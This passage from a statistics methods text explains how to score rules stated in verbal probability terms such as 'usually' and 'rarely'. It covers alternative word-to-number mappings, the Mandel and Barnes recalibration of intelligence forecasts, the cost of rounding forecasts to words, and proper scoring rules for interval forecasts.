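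A sweep gives the ends of a range the same weight as the middle. The evaluator can instead draw mappings at random from the distribution of human answers, score every respondent with each draw, and report how often the ranking holds. Suppose readings of "usually" average 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and readings of "almost always" average 0.92 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two are roughly bell-shaped and independent, the person beats the model in about 60% of draws, which is too close to 50% to support a ranking.

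To reflect the doubt about what one particular respondent means, the draws must vary as much as individual readers' answers do. Drawing from the uncertainty in the averages would greatly understate that doubt, although it would be right for asking what readers infer on average. With 187 ratings of "usually", the average has a standard error of only about 0.01, so the person would win almost every time. If the individual answers are available, it is better to draw one reader at a time and use all of that reader's numbers, because some readers consistently give higher numbers than others.

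**The evaluator can find the best and worst scores among all mappings that keep the words in order.** This can assume only that "rarely" means a lower probability than "usually". The best score is 0.118 for the original rule and 0.236 for the backwards rule from "Choosing a mapping". Since 0.236 is no better than the base rate, the evaluator can reject the backwards rule without choosing any numbers.

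The worst score is less useful. If "usually" and "rarely" could both mean 0.95, the original rule could score 0.561. Even requiring "usually" to be at least 0.50 and "rarely" at most 0.50 allows a score of 0.250, worse than the base rate's, because both words could still mean 0.50. The evaluator needs to set narrower limits for the worst score to be informative. The best score is only a bound because it uses the held-out labels, so it shouldn't replace the headline score.

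The evaluator can fit a single alternative mapping on separate items, keeping the words in their assumed order of strength. This means taking the frequencies measured on other rules, as described in "Choosing a mapping", and merging any neighbouring words whose frequencies are in the wrong order. For example, suppose the evaluator has assumed that "usually" is stronger than "often", but "often" clauses hold for 18 of 25 items (0.72) and "usually" clauses for 34 of 50 (0.68). Both words then get the pooled frequency, 52/75 or 0.69. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. Rare words get unstable values, so the evaluator should report how many items each value is based on.

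### Remapping intelligence analysts' numbers

The study by Mandel and Barnes shows how much a new mapping can improve calibration in practice. Its 1,514 forecasts came from 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit, who wrote them between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts added a number from a nine-point scale to their wording, as in "very unlikely [1/10]" or "almost certain [9/10]". The Brier score of 0.074 uses those numbers, so it measures the forecasts under the analysts' own mapping. The finished reports gave policymakers only the words, and the probabilities they inferred could have scored better or worse.

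The result also depended on which forecasts were scored. Of 3,881 judgements, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those had a number. About a fifth of these numbered forecasts were too imprecise for the coders to say whether the event had happened. When Mandel and Barnes gave these forecasts partial outcomes of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, the Brier score rose to 0.090. Adding the vague forecasts instead, at a probability of 0.50 as described earlier, raised the score to 0.097. A forecast of 0.50 has the same loss whether or not the event happens, so this treatment doesn't reward or penalise analysts for what they meant by "could".

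The analysts were underconfident: events they considered likely happened even more often than their numbers implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. To correct this, Mandel and Barnes moved every forecast f away from one half with the formula

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by a. They tried values of a from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. They then replaced each result with the nearest point on the original scale, so that the unit could actually use it:

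| Analyst's number | New number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

Miscalibration fell from 0.016 to 0.002, which means the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. If discrimination stayed about the same, the Brier score would have dropped from 0.074 to roughly 0.060, with no change in what the analysts knew or wrote.

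One reason for caution is that the new scale turns 0.10 into 0 and 0.90 into 1, so a single wrong forecast among these would make the log score infinite. Another is that Mandel and Barnes chose the correction using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. They warn against overfitting and advise other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts first. For example, applying the same formula to the inbox forecasts would raise "usually" from 0.70 to about 0.87 and lower "rarely" from 0.10 to about 0.01. "Usually" was too low, but "rarely" was already right, so the Brier score would worsen from 0.122 to 0.125 and the log score from 0.406 to 0.502.

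A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), is closer to the problem of scoring stated rules because its numbers were translated from verbal probabilities. Of its 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 used language precise enough to translate, and these again showed very good discrimination and calibration, with some underconfidence. The other 1,609 (44%) were too imprecise. Even with all of those set to 0.50, the full set did much better than several guessing strategies. This supports the claim that the analysts had skill, but a Brier score for the full set would depend heavily on the choice of 0.50.

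### The cost of rounding numbers to words

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) estimated how much accuracy forecasters lose by using words instead of numbers. They used 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers who, between 2011 and 2015, gave percentages for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

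Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 1 into ranges that correspond to common verbal schemes, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, and recomputed the Brier score. Phrases such as "we assess" only indicate that something is more likely than not, which gives two ranges. "Low", "moderate" and "high" confidence give three. The official lists of probability words give seven, either equal in width or, in the 2015 version, narrower at the ends. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score for each question.

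| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven ranges, 2015 version | Seven equal ranges | Three ranges | Two ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most. Their percentage increases are large partly because their original scores were very small. Rounding a correct forecast of 0 to 0.07, the middle of the lowest of seven equal ranges, adds only 0.005 to the Brier score, but that is a 250% increase on a question with a score of 0.002. The median increases for superforecasters were much smaller, at 1.7%, 10.2%, 54.7% and 141.7%. The order is still the same, and it makes sense that people who can distinguish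 2% from 10% lose more when both become "remote".

The formula at the start of this section gives a rough estimate of how much rounding increases the loss. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and spreads forecasts evenly over the scale, rounding to the middle of a range increases the average loss by the square of the range's width divided by 12. The increase is 0.002 for seven equal ranges, 0.009 for three and 0.021 for two. So a respondent with seven well-understood words loses little compared with one who gives percentages, but a respondent who says only that it "tends to" do something can lose ten times as much.

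When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven equal ranges, the log scores of most forecasters' predictions below 0.14 or above 0.86 improved, by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. They had first changed forecasts of 0 and 1, which made up 19% of the data, to 0.01 and 0.99. A moderate mapping reduces the penalty for overconfident forecasters' worst mistakes, so it may give too good a score to a respondent who says "never" too freely.

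The forecasters also varied in how finely they could usefully divide the probability scale. The average superforecaster needed about 11 ranges before rounding stopped causing a detectable loss of accuracy. Forecasters who had trained in probability or worked in a team tended to need more ranges, while education and numeracy made no clear difference.

However, nobody in the tournament replaced their numbers with words. Friedman and colleagues assumed that a forecaster would pick the right word and that readers would know its exact range. Surveys of verbal probability show that readers often don't, so the loss from using actual words is probably larger than the study estimated. This is a reason to ask for numbers when respondents state their rules, and to expect the largest benefit from those who know themselves best.

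### Scores for intervals

If "usually" could mean anything from 0.60 to 0.85, an evaluator may prefer to use that interval as the forecast. The simplest approach is to score every number in it and report the range of Brier scores, which for the inbox is 0.118 to 0.134. A range doesn't give a single figure for ranking respondents, and a respondent could widen its interval to improve its best score.

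One existing score penalises width. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, describes how a group that combined Covid-19 forecasts scored an interval from l to u when the quantity turned out to be x:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from x to the interval, or 0 if x is inside it)

Here α sets the penalty for missing. With α = 0.2, the score encourages forecasters to report an interval they think has an 80% chance of containing x.

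This score works for the share of the 40 emails from colleagues that the respondent marks, but not for single labels. A label is 0 or 1, so it always falls outside an interval such as 0.60 to 0.85. If the respondent marks 80% of the emails, that interval has an average penalty of 2.65 when scored against the labels, while the uninformative interval from 0 to 1 has a penalty of only 1. When scored against the share of 0.80, the interval from 0.60 to 0.85 has a penalty of 0.25, the narrower interval from 0.70 to 0.75 has 0.55 because it misses the share, and the interval from 0 to 1 still has 1. The respondent must then give an interval for the share in that batch, which has to allow for chance variation in a small sample as well as the respondent's uncertainty about its own habits.

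Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, single-number score is strictly proper for intervals of probability. This means that no such score always makes the honest interval the single best report. For example, applying the Brier score to the interval's midpoint gives 0.60 to 0.80 the same score as 0.50 to 0.90, so the respondent has no reason to report the right width. Adding a penalty for width makes things worse, because the respondent would then do best to report 0.70 alone.

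Later work disagrees about how much this matters:

- Konek thinks such scores are still useful, for example for training neural networks, which requires a smooth loss function. He also argues that an incentive to shade one's report can be desirable. If experts are so afraid of being wrong that they give very wide intervals, a score that pushes them to narrow these may extract more information.
- Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a forecast by the losses of someone who acts on it, assuming that this person always prepares for the worst case. Their scores are proper in the weak sense that no other forecast can beat the true set of probabilities. However, for any given loss function there are cases in which a single number does just as well, so the respondent may have no reason to give an interval.
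- Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, blame the impossibility on leaving out the person who will use the forecast. A forecaster with an interval in mind can't tell which report is best until it knows whether the user will average over the interval or assume the worst. They obtain a strictly proper score by having the user announce several such rules and pick one at random.

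These results are compatible, since the later ones either weaken the requirement or bring in a user. The method of Singh and colleagues is the most promising for respondents who actually have an interval in mind. But it requires them to understand the lottery and to evaluate their prospects by whichever rule it selects, which seems demanding for someone describing how they sort email.

In most cases the evaluator doesn't need any of this. If the interval comes from the evaluator's doubt about what "usually" means, the range of scores is enough, because the respondent isn't reporting an interval and has no incentive to distort one. If the respondent is unsure of its own frequency, the evaluator can ask for a single best estimate and score it with an ordinary proper scoring rule.

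### What to report

An evaluator can state some conclusions without naming a mapping, while others mean little without it. These are the main cases from the inbox, leaving aside sampling error:

| Conclusion | Name the mapping? |
|---|---|
| The respondent marks 80% of emails from colleagues and 10% of others | No |
| The rule's conditions separate important from unimportant emails | No |
| The hedges are in the right order | No, if readers agree that "usually" is stronger than "rarely" |
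| The fitted model predicts better than the rule | No, because no mapping gets the rule below 0.118 |
| The rule beats the base rate | Give the range of values for which it does |
| The rule has a Brier score of 0.122 and a skill of 48% | Yes |
| The rule is worth 62 labelled emails | Yes, with the figures for other mappings |
| "Usually" was too weak a word | Yes |
| The person describes its labelling better than the model, which used other words | Yes, with the share of mappings that agree |

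The report on any stated rule should also include:

- the number for every hedge, its source, and the date on which the evaluator fixed it
- whether all respondents share the mapping or each has its own
- the lowest and highest scores over the published ranges, under both the Brier and log scores
- the smallest change to a hedge's number that would reverse each main conclusion
- how many items depend on vague words or silent cases, and what forecasts they got
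- the clipping limit, if any forecast could reach 0 or 1
- the sampling error of each clause's observed frequency, next to the number that the mapping gives it
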